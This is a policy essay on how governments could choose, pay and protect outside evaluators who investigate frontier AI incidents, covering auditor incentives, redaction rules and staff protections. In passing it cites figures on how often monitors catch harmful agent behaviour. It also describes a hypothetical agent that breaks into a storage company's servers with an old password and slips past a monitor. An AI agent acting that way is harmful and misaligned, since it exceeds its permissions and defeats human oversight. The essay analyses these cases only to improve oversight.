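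Assessors could avoid some of this by giving promises they were unable to assess the same prominence as promises the developer broke, so that vague wording no longer produced a clean report. They could also list every promise the developer had weakened since the last assessment. But only a legal minimum for the content of frameworks, as in the FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint, would constrain a company that does not mind looking bad.

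The assessment is still useful, although the objection is right about the limits of a clean report. A developer that ignores even easy promises is unlikely to keep harder ones, and a government would want to know about such failures before relying on the developer's framework in a law.

### What a roster could be asked to judge

Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the company's application of it are good enough for the risks. The FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint differ on who should judge adequacy, but both treat that judgment as a single task, although it combines a question of fact with a question about how much danger the public should accept.

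Listed organisations are well placed to answer the factual part of a compliance question, such as how often a monitor catches harmful behaviour. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR finding that monitors caught 52% of harmful behaviour on average when they could not read an agent's written reasoning, and 80% when they could. Further testing cannot settle whether missing one case in five is acceptable, because that depends on what the agent could do in the cases the monitor misses and on who would bear the harm.

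Developers have mostly not said how much risk they consider acceptable. In the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining it. An organisation asked today whether a framework is adequate would usually have to set its own limit on risk, and two equally competent organisations could give opposite answers because one is more cautious. Elected governments have a much better claim to set that limit than METR or an accounting firm does.

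Once a government has set minimum standards, checking a framework against them is much closer to compliance work, and a listed organisation could do it. In any call-out before then, officials should ask the assessors to report separately on whether the developer kept each promise and how well the promised safeguard worked when they tested it. Officials could then take the assessors' advice on whether the results were good enough, but issue the decision in their own names.

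## Who chooses the organisation and who pays it

An assessor that depends on repeat work has a reason to please whoever gives it that work, and in frontier AI that is nearly always the developer being assessed. Payment matters too, but a company that pays the whole bill may have little influence over the result if it cannot choose the assessor, negotiate the fee or cancel the contract. OpenAI paid no fee for the Hugging Face investigation but still had a lot of influence over it, because it controlled the evidence and the invitation to investigate.

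A government setting up a roster has four main options.

| Arrangement | Existing example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer chooses and pays** | Accenture's work at Anthropic, the auditors under the White House Accord | The developer can replace a strict assessor with a lenient one |
| **Developer chooses from an approved list and pays** | Payment-card investigators, Europe's notified bodies | The developer can still pick the most lenient organisation on the list |
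| **Government chooses, developer pays** | A minority of the UK's skilled-person reviews | The assessor may want other work from the developer |
| **Government chooses, a common fund or the state pays** | The pollution audits in an experiment in Gujarat, India | Officials may have their own preferences, and someone has to keep the fund going |

### When leniency pays

Suppose an assessor discovers that a developer released a model without a promised test. It can report a breach, or it can call the evidence inconclusive. Let F be the future fees it hopes to earn from the developer, and d the drop in its chance of earning them if it reports the breach. Let P be what it would lose if someone exposed its leniency, and q the chance of that happening. Softening the report pays when:

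d × F > q × P

The numbers below are illustrative. The $5 million is five yearly assessments at $1 million each, and the $10 million is the other business an assessor would lose if the government removed it from the roster. The 20% chance of exposure assumes that a supervisor rechecks a third of reports and spots leniency in 60% of the lenient ones it rechecks.

| | Work at stake (F) | Drop in chance of getting it (d) | Value protected by leniency | Expected penalty (q × P) | Net gain from leniency |
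|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer chooses freely** | $5m | 50 points | $2.5m | 10% × $10m = $1m | +$1.5m |
| **Developer chooses from a supervised list** | $5m | 50 points | $2.5m | 20% × $10m = $2m | +$0.5m |
| **Government assigns** | $5m | 0 | $0 | 20% × $10m = $2m | −$2m |
| **Government assigns, but the assessor also hopes for consulting work** | $30m | 10 points | $3m | 20% × $10m = $2m | +$1m |

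Better supervision helps, but in the second row supervisors would have to expose more than a quarter of lenient reports to make leniency unprofitable. If the government assigns the assessor, leniency brings no gain, so even a weak penalty is enough to deter it. This is a big advantage with a small roster, because a government can hardly threaten to remove one of its four organisations. If the assessor expected to lose only $5 million if exposed, leniency would earn it $1.5 million on the supervised list but cost it $1 million under assignment.

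As the last row shows, a large consulting contract can undo all of this, because the assessor wants the developer's consulting work even though the developer no longer chooses who assesses it.

Assessors also care about their reputations and about telling the truth, and many would report the breach even if it lost them money. METR and Redwood published embarrassing findings about OpenAI even though they had good reason to be gentle. But a developer that can choose its assessor will tend to avoid those who would report a breach, so the work may gradually go to assessors who care less about their reputations and the truth.

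Assignment by the government also gives the assessor a reason to please officials. A government that uses a developer's models, or has praised the company in public, may prefer a reassuring report. Drawing lots among the eligible organisations would make it harder for officials to reward a friendly one.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many high-polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

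The existing system already had many of the safeguards that a roster would have. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years running. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost around 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

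The researchers randomly divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
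- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings best matched the repeats earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, they reported 93% of plants as compliant, but repeat measurements found 59% over the limit. Auditors working under the new system were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, though a suspicious number of their readings still fell just below the limit.

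Some audit firms (15 of 34 in the second year) worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully about the plants that had not chosen it. This result matters most for a roster because it means the new system did not succeed merely by attracting better auditors. If a government vetted organisations carefully but then let developers choose among them, it would be relying on safeguards much like those that failed in Gujarat.

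Better information led the plants to pollute less, but most of those over the limit stayed over it. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their water pollution. They had the most to fear, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. A few plants in the comparison group had very high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

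The researchers introduced the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. If the plant still chose its auditor, the auditor would have to weigh the risk of being caught by a repeat check against the business that a reputation for leniency could bring. If the fee did not cover the work, even a randomly assigned auditor might skip the measurements.

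### Fewer assessors and fewer developers

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. On an AI roster of four organisations, busy schedules and conflicts of interest might leave only one available. The developer could then predict which organisation would be chosen and try to win its favour well before any incident.

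There are few developers, too. An evaluator that upsets OpenAI has perhaps five other comparable companies to study, so it will want to stay on good terms with all of them even if a government assigns every official case. A small roster also concentrates power among the evaluators. The Straits Times reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

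Repeat checks would be harder to arrange. An engineering college could take another sample from the same pipe a week or two later, and the colleges were not competing with the auditors for plants. On an AI roster, the second team would probably be the first team's rivals or former colleagues. Also, no instrument measures whether a report has correctly explained an agent's behaviour, so the government would have little basis for paying a bonus for accuracy. It could reward narrower skills that it can score, such as finding staged break-ins that officials have planted among real transcripts.

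A flat fee would be a mistake for incident investigations because their length can be hard to predict. The pollution auditors spent about a day at each plant in each of three seasons, so their costs were predictable. The Hugging Face team planned to stay two days but needed six, because it noticed that most of its data was missing. Under a flat fee, it would have lost money on the extra days. A roster should instead pay a fixed daily rate, and the government office, not the developer, should approve extra days.

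These differences weaken the case for random selection much more than the case for letting the government choose. If two or three organisations are eligible, officials can draw lots. If only one is, they can appoint it and ask a university researcher with no ties to either side to review its draft.

### Skilled-person reviews in the UK

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, runs the closest existing equivalent of a roster of experts who can be called in when needed. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it can require an outside expert, known as a skilled person, to review a bank, insurer or other regulated firm. It can use this power when something has gone wrong or when it wants further analysis, so the power covers both incidents and compliance.

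The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* describes two ways to appoint an expert. In the first, the regulated firm proposes a candidate, the FCA approves the choice, and the firm signs the contract. In the second, the FCA hires the expert itself from a standing panel that covers 12 subject areas. It holds a tender where appropriate, and it compares the candidates' technical skill, available staff, conflicts of interest and commercial terms. A firm making its own appointment can use the panel but does not have to.

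Whichever route it takes, the FCA sets the scope and the firm pays. An AI office could copy this arrangement immediately. In July 2026, OpenAI both chose its investigators and limited their questions. Even if a regulator had controlled only the questions, the result would have changed a good deal.

The FCA rarely appoints the expert itself. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*, it used the power 31 times that year and chose the expert in only five cases. From April to June 2026 it commissioned another eight reviews and chose none of the experts. There may be good reasons for this in each case, and letting the firm find someone saves officials from running a tender. But an AI office short of time could easily do the same by habit. A law that made government selection the default and required written reasons for any exception would make that less likely.

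The 19 reviews completed in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million, or £2.5 million each on average, but the cost varied widely. The FCA's *Reference Case Number*, a reply to a freedom-of-information request, puts the total for the three insurance reviews at about £625,000, so the other 16 averaged about £2.9 million each. This variation is another reason not to set a flat fee for investigations.

A bank that nominates its own reviewer can choose a firm that hopes to work for it again. The big accounting firms do many of these reviews and also sell banks other services. The FCA can veto a bad choice, but this gives it much less control than choosing the reviewer itself. The bank also pays for the review without controlling its scope, so neither the regulator nor the reviewer has a strong reason to keep the work short.

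Reviews can take years. In January 2014 the FCA commissioned a review of how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses, and it received the final report in September 2016. In that much time, an AI developer would replace the model under review several times.

The people harmed may also have no way to challenge a reviewer. After Barclays and other banks mis-sold complex interest-rate products to small businesses, Barclays hired KPMG as the skilled person to check its compensation offers. One customer, Holmcroft Properties, thought its offer was unfair and took KPMG to court. In 2018 the Court of Appeal held that KPMG's role was not open to judicial review, the procedure for challenging public bodies. The regulator had approved KPMG's appointment, but KPMG was working under a private contract with Barclays. If a developer signs the contract with an AI investigator, the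 victims of an incident could be in the same position. A government can avoid this by signing the contract itself and taking responsibility for the result.

### Credit-rating agencies and a market for AI auditors

Credit-rating agencies show how badly official approval can work when customers choose who assesses them. Before 2008, US regulators recognised a few agencies, and banks that bundled mortgages into securities chose which one to hire and paid its fee. An agency that refused to give a bundle the top rating, AAA, could lose the job to a competitor. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the commission that Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis.

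The crash in house prices surprised many people who had no such conflict of interest, so downgrades alone do not prove that fees distorted the ratings. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite provide better evidence. The first compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that the companies paid and an agency that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. The second found that an agency's internal monitoring staff judged complex securities more accurately than the business-minded team that rated them, so the agency had the knowledge to rate them better.

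The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects licensed AI auditors to behave as the rating agencies did. Developers would favour auditors that met the government's minimum standard quickly and cheaply, and any auditor that did more would lose customers. He thinks the rating agencies behaved rationally, because the penalties for bad ratings were modest and would not arrive for about a decade.

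Delaying the penalty greatly changes the earlier calculation. If an assessor discounts the future at 10% a year, losing $10 million in ten years is like losing $3.9 million today. The expected penalty on the supervised list drops from $2 million to less than $0.8 million, and the gain from leniency rises from $0.5 million to $1.7 million. The agencies' actual penalties came late. Standard & Poor's settled with the US government and a group of states for about $1.4 billion in 2015, and Moody's for about $860 million in 2017.

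Scholl also doubts that customers would demand strict audits. Someone buying a building wants strict fire inspections because they do not want it to burn down. But a company buying an AI model would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, and might take light checks as a sign that the developer had focused on useful features.

He was answering Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* does not discuss the rating agencies, but the comparison with them fits Fathom's position less well than Scholl's description suggests. Fathom wants verifiers to test the models with their own methods, and it criticises an OpenAI proposal under which developers would hire their own auditors. It prefers a corps of government-licensed evaluators with protections against financial dependence.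 It would make verification compulsory where the risks are catastrophic, and it accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary schemes better than compulsory ones.

That concession answers much of the objection, at least for the kind of incident a roster would handle. But Fathom does not specify who would match a verifier to a developer, and a licence alone will not remove the incentive, which the rating agencies had despite their official recognition.

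Scholl also argues against having the government assign auditors at random, because they would no longer compete, and supporters expect competition to improve the science of testing. But the accuracy bonuses in Gujarat made auditors compete on truthfulness instead of price. A roster could similarly give more cases to organisations whose reports prove accurate when rechecked. Also, most of the new methods in 2026 came from non-profits that were not competing for developers' fees, so ending that competition might do little harm.

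Politics may be a bigger obstacle than economics. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities. The final law only ordered a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the idea. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

### Conflicts of interest among AI evaluators

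Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" The answer has to include more than fees, because developers can also offer AI evaluators consulting work, computing power, access and jobs.

#### Other business with developers

Accenture's position at Anthropic resembles the last row of the calculation. When the two companies launched their joint business group, Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. NPR found that the companies' press releases on the evaluation work did not address this potential conflict of interest.

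The AI Evaluator Forum's letter rules out evaluators that a frontier developer owns or governs. It also rules out those that have other significant business with frontier developers, which would exclude Accenture. A government might prefer a narrower rule that barred Accenture only from assessing Anthropic, but a firm with a large practice built around Claude also has a reason to be hard on OpenAI and Google. The Forum's broader rule is safer, but it would probably exclude most of the large consulting firms, which have far more staff than METR or Apollo. Those consulting firms could still lend individual specialists to a team that another organisation leads, for jobs such as checking approval records.

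Desai points out that a firm may also have a conflict of interest because it helped to design the safety controls it now has to test. The rules should bar such a firm from that assessment even if its consulting contract has ended, which a ban on current business would not do.

#### Free computing

NPR reports that METR disclosed an incentive to keep a "cordial relationship" with AI developers, because they give it free computing power and it works on unreleased models. OpenAI is also supplying Apollo Research and Transluce with computing power for their current assessments, according to the terms Zvi quotes.

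Some dependence on the developer is unavoidable, since only OpenAI can run an unreleased OpenAI model or let someone else run it. A government could require the developer to provide a set amount of computing to whichever organisation the government sends, so that the developer could not use computing to reward one organisation or punish another. A developer that gives an evaluator free use of its models for other research can withdraw it after a critical report. Listed organisations should therefore pay for that use themselves, with help from the common fund if necessary.

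#### Future access

Evaluators need to see new models early to stay expert, and developers decide who sees them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Under the Forum's AEF-1 standard, evaluators disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. In one disclosure, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, said OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. It got four, although AEF-1 suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut back its assessment to fit.

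Disclosure tells readers about the problem but doesn't reduce the developer's bargaining power. A call-out would remove that power in official cases, but the same organisations would still want voluntary access for their research, and a developer could retaliate by restricting it. Forbidding listed organisations to do voluntary work would do more harm than good, because they would lose touch with the technology. A milder rule would require a developer that ends or reduces an evaluator's access within a year of a critical report to explain why to the roster office, which could then publish the explanation.

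#### Staff who change sides

An investigator may hope to work for the company under investigation, which can usually pay more than a non-profit. Such moves are hard to prevent. METR, for example, is based in California, where the law voids most agreements that bar employees from joining another company.

US accounting law avoids this problem by restricting the firm instead of the person. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm cannot audit a company for a year if someone from its audit team has become the company's chief executive or finance chief. A roster could apply a similar rule to senior investigators. However, a developer could then get a strict organisation disqualified by hiring one of its investigators. To prevent that, the government should be able to waive the ban when the organisation has done nothing wrong and can supply a different team.

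Some ties are personal, such as a marriage or an old friendship. In a field this small, excluding everyone who has one would leave nobody to send. The conflict checks at each call-out should cover close relationships too, so that the office can leave out the people concerned.

#### Donors

Philanthropic money lets evaluators work without fees from developers, but donors have interests too. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic could gain from a lenient report on Anthropic or a harsh one on OpenAI. A donor who gives because AI seems dangerous may be more willing to renew a grant after an alarming finding. An organisation can best answer doubts of this kind, such as those about METR's ties to Anthropic's investors, by naming its large donors and their holdings in AI companies. Supervisors who recheck reports should look for exaggeration as well as leniency.

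Donations can also stop. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small to sustain the field.

### Paying from a common fund

That plan proposes that frontier developers pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and help provide the first payment. Anthropic also thinks pooled or government money should replace its direct payments to Accenture in the long run, according to The Straits Times.

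A pooled fund prevents a single developer from cutting off its own assessor's funding. But the Forum is the developers' industry body, and its members could agree to withhold money from an assessor that had embarrassed several of them. Developers should therefore be required to contribute, and the government should manage the fund. In the United States, this would take an act of Congress. Paying assessors from ordinary government spending would avoid relying on developers, but politicians could then cut the money in any annual budget.

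The sums are small by the industry's standards. If the fund paid for six compliance assessments a year at $1 million each and nine incident investigations at $3 million each, roughly the average cost of a skilled-person review, it would spend $33 million a year. Keeping extra investigators on call would add $4.5 million, bringing the total to $37.5 million. Anthropic plans to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in evaluation capacity.

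Developers could pay a levy in proportion to their revenue or to the computing power they use for training. If each developer were instead charged for its own investigations, as the FCA does, careful companies would not pay for careless ones. But a developer that faced a bill of several million dollars whenever it reported an incident would have another reason not to report it. A levy avoids this problem, and the government can still punish carelessness with fines that do not go to the assessor.

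If a law leaves the first choice with the developer, ARI's plan to have the government assign a second verifier would reduce the harm. In the earlier example, a second verifier with a 60% chance of exposing leniency would raise the expected penalty to $6 million, far more than the $2.5 million that leniency protects. But every job would then need two teams, which a roster of four organisations could seldom spare.

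## Confidentiality, publication and legal protection

An investigator chosen and paid independently of the developer is of little use if the developer can remove the findings from the published report. But developers do have real secrets, and CNA noted in October 2026 that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals.

A government should settle the rules on confidentiality, publication and legal protection before an incident. A developer will open its records more readily if it knows that trade secrets and unfixed weaknesses will stay private. Investigators need to be free to state their conclusions in their own words, and readers need to see where a report leaves something out. Staff need to know that they won't lose their jobs for answering honestly.

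### From draft to published report

Investigators can let the developer check their work and still keep editorial control, which is the final say over what a published report concludes and includes. A columnist in Financial Express argues that correcting facts does not amount to editorial control.

In the imaginary case of the agent that used an old password to break into a storage company's servers, the investigators send their draft to the developer and the roster office on the same day, so the office can later see everything that changed. The developer then has five working days to point out errors. If the draft says that staff closed three monitoring alerts in January and the logs show two, the investigators correct the number. If the developer thinks the alerts were too vague to act on, that is a matter of judgment, so the developer can write a reply for the investigators to print with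 the report.

In the same five days, the developer can ask the office to withhold particular passages. Each request must specify the passage, the harm publication would cause, and how long the risk would last. Charnock and colleagues describe limits proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a developer could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" is the risky category, since almost any bad finding could hurt sales. The roster's rules should limit it to information a competitor could use, such as a training method.

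An official in the roster office decides each request within another five working days, with advice from a security specialist who has no ties to the developer. The table shows how the official might rule in the storage case.

| Passage | Developer's reason for withholding it | Decision | What the public reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The folder that held the password** | Other agents could look there | Withhold until the developer has cleared it, or for 90 days at most | The agent found a working password in an old file |
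| **The setting that let the agent avoid the monitor** | An attacker could copy it | Withhold until repaired, or for 90 days at most | The monitor missed some of the agent's sessions |
| **The method used to train the agent** | A competitor could copy it | Withhold the method but not the finding | Training rewarded agents for finding passwords |
| **The two alerts that staff closed** | It would damage the company's reputation | Publish | The whole passage |

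The 90-day limit comes from software security, where Google's Project Zero team usually gives a company that long to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Without a limit, a developer could keep a passage secret by never finishing the fix. The office could extend the limit if publication would endanger other companies.

Officials may have their own reasons to withhold information, so investigators should be free to say in the report that they disagreed with a decision to do so. A developer that is refused a request to withhold material may go to court. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation if it discloses trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential, so the office should be careful what it promises. The office can publish the rest of the report while a court considers the disputed passage.

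Finally, the investigators mark each omission and explain how it affects their conclusions. For example, they might write that the missing monitor setting does not change their finding about the cause, but that readers cannot check their estimate of how many sessions the monitor missed. Occasionally, the position of an omission would help an attacker by showing which safeguard is flawed, so the report could give only the number of omissions.

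### The terms OpenAI agreed in 2026

The Hugging Face report opens with a redaction statement, where Wijk and colleagues say that no unmarked omission was important to their conclusions. This is useful, but readers cannot learn from it how many passages OpenAI removed or why. Charnock and colleagues point out that OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. OpenAI seems to have used this right sparingly, but the agreement did not require it to.

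The table compares these terms with three later sets. Apollo's are as Zvi quotes them, and Transluce's come from Transluce's own announcement.

| Assessment | What OpenAI could keep out of the public report | What the evaluators could tell readers about omissions |
|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face investigation** (August) | Almost any non-public information | Whether the omissions mattered to the conclusions |
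| **METR and Redwood's monitoring pilot** (October) | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive information within it | Nothing, unless OpenAI agreed |
| **Apollo Research** (November) | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | How the omissions affect the conclusions |
| **Transluce** (November) | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

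The November terms are clearly better than the monitoring pilot's because Transluce has editorial control and will report which access requests OpenAI declined. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models would badly damage an incident investigation. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal-only model, so investigators bound by this rule could have published almost nothing about them. Transluce can partly work around the ban because it is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests and can publish results from released models.

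OpenAI's announcement of the four assessments lists protocols for resolving disputes and for "responsible disclosure periods". Under Transluce's terms, a disagreement about redactions goes first to its contact at OpenAI, and then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, though Transluce can also go to the committee directly. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but part of the organisation that controls the company, so it is a weaker arbiter than a government office. Transluce's complete findings will go to the committee, so at least some people with power over OpenAI will know what the public version leaves out.

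Companies have accepted less control than this. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without their approval. Yet OpenAI insisted on approving METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Since OpenAI has accepted both arrangements, it probably doesn't need the right to approve publication to protect its secrets.

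### What the government should see

In a voluntary assessment, Charnock and colleagues would have evaluators turn to the government only if the developer's own safety executive and board failed to act. Under a roster, the government orders the investigation, so it should receive a fuller report every time. That version could include:

- the working details of an attack, so that agencies can check whether they are exposed
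- any answers from a model that would help someone make a weapon
- the names of other organisations with the same weakness, until they have had time to repair it
- trade secrets that officials need in order to understand the cause

The government does not need the names of staff who spoke in confidence, or the customer records the agent copied. The roster office should withhold the full report from officials who buy AI models, and require prosecutors to get a court order to see it.

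Competitors and journalists can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority can face prosecution. Files still leak, so officials could read the most dangerous details on a secure computer without taking copies.

#### Alerts before the report is finished

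Investigators should alert the roster office the same day, without waiting for a draft report, if they have good reason to believe that an agent is still active outside the developer's control, that someone is stealing a model's weights, or that another organisation is exposed and doesn't know it. They would normally tell the developer at the same time, since its engineers can act fastest. If they think someone at the developer is destroying evidence, they should tell the office first.

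Suppose the investigators find on their third day that the maintenance agent also had a working password for a hospital's servers. They do not know whether it used the password, and finding out could take a week. The hospital could change the password within minutes of a phone call. The exposure of one hospital password probably would not count as the imminent catastrophic risk that verifiers would have to report under the FRONTIER Act. In any warning, the investigators should say how sure they are, because a false alarm could shut down a service unnecessarily.

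### Talking to staff

Engineers know things that no document records, such as which alerts everyone ignores. Charnock and colleagues add that interviews let evaluators compare the official account with what staff have seen. The developer has less control over interviews than over documents, because an employee may mention an unrelated secret or a concern they have never raised with a manager.

OpenAI keeps much of that control under its November terms. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

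There is a reasonable case for asking a company to confirm what one employee says, since the employee may be wrong. But an engineer who wants to report that managers ignored a warning could do so only with the company's knowledge, and the company would decide whether to confirm the report. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people it has not yet approved.

#### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the Journal's reports at length.

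Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that developers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

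Balesni, who also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, gave a similar account, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

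OpenAI disputes all of this. In a statement of 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said it had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what they had described publicly. OpenAI told NPR that they had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and gave no further details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

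Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, but he could still have told METR something that OpenAI's rules forbade him to share. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, although Korbak then said the company wanted to "quietly walk back" Altman's promise of employee-like access.

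Whoever is right, other OpenAI employees now have a reason to be careful, because two people who worked closely with outside investigators lost their jobs and the company has not said publicly what they did wrong. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A roster should make such rules compulsory.

The call-out could state that staff are free to answer the investigators' questions and to contact them privately. A developer would still need the power to dismiss someone who gave source code to a friend at an evaluator. But it would have to send its reasons and evidence to the roster office in confidence before dismissing anyone who had spoken to investigators in the past year. The office would not need a veto over the dismissal. If the employee later sued, a court could compare the reasons the developer gave the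 office with those it gave in court.

Current law leaves gaps in protection for people who report dangers. California's SB 53 protects safety staff at large frontier developers who report certain dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but it does not list outside evaluators as recipients. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but it might not cover an engineer who reports a practice that is dangerous yet legal.

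### Privilege and compelled disclosure

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why staff and lawyers worry about what happens to an investigator's notes. According to ITPro, the attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A court can order an outside evaluator, like most other witnesses, to hand over its notes and drafts. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance that the evaluator will tell the developer about such an order where the law allows, and will ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

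Legal privilege lets a company withhold from its opponents some communications with its lawyers and some work done to prepare for a lawsuit. It would probably not cover a report ordered by a government. After the bank Capital One suffered a data breach in 2019, its lawyers commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing, largely because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. By contrast, the retailer Target used two teams, and a court let it withhold most of the work the second team had done for its lawyers.

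A developer that runs a separate inquiry of this kind may refuse to share the results, because in most US courts a company that shows a privileged document to a government agency can no longer withhold it from anyone else. Congress has made an exception for banks, which can give privileged documents to their regulators and still withhold them from other people. A roster law could make the same exception for developers. It should also make clear that a developer cannot hide a system log by sending it to a lawyer, since privilege protects what people tell their lawyers and not the underlying facts.

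Staff need a separate protection, because a court may later order an investigator to break a promise of confidentiality. In the US, federal certificates of confidentiality bar health researchers from naming study participants in most legal proceedings without the participants' consent. A similar certificate could protect engineers whom investigators interview.

### Protecting the investigators

Investigators could face claims for breaking a confidentiality agreement, disclosing trade secrets, entering computer systems without permission, or defamation. Even a weak claim could be expensive enough to make a small non-profit soften its report. Charnock and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. They also suggest that individual evaluators be protected from retaliation by the developer or their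 own employer if they report serious dangers to the authorities.

A safe harbour in a contract binds only the developer. In the storage case, the evidence includes another company's customer records, and neither that company nor its customers have agreed to the safe harbour. A statute could protect good-faith investigators against claims from anyone. It should not cover investigators who go beyond the call-out or publish what the office has decided to withhold.

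Careless work is harder to deal with. The women who received PIP implants could sue TÜV Rheinland for negligence, and complete immunity for investigators would leave people in their position without compensation. The government could instead pay successful claims for honest mistakes. Victims would be compensated without bankrupting one of the few qualified organisations, and officials would have a financial reason to supervise the investigators properly.

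### Candour against accountability

US law keeps an air-accident investigation's findings on cause out of damages suits, partly so that people will speak openly. The case for doing the same with AI has become stronger since the summer. OpenAI's researchers spoke openly in August without any special protection, but California had not yet sued. Engineers who are asked about an ignored alert in future investigations will know that their answers could help a state attorney general's lawsuit.

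Victims would bear the cost. If customers of the storage company sued, they would have to pay to reconstruct the incident themselves, even though the best account of it was in a report they could not use. A developer might even welcome an investigation if it kept damaging material out of court.

A 2005 federal law created a workable compromise for hospitals. They can send analyses of medical errors to patient-safety organisations that the government has listed, and people who sue generally cannot obtain those analyses. Patients can still get their medical records and sue over what happened. For an AI incident, courts could likewise refuse to admit the interviews and the investigators' opinions on cause, but allow transcripts, system logs and internal messages. The published report would still help victims, because their lawyers could use it to work out which records to ask for.

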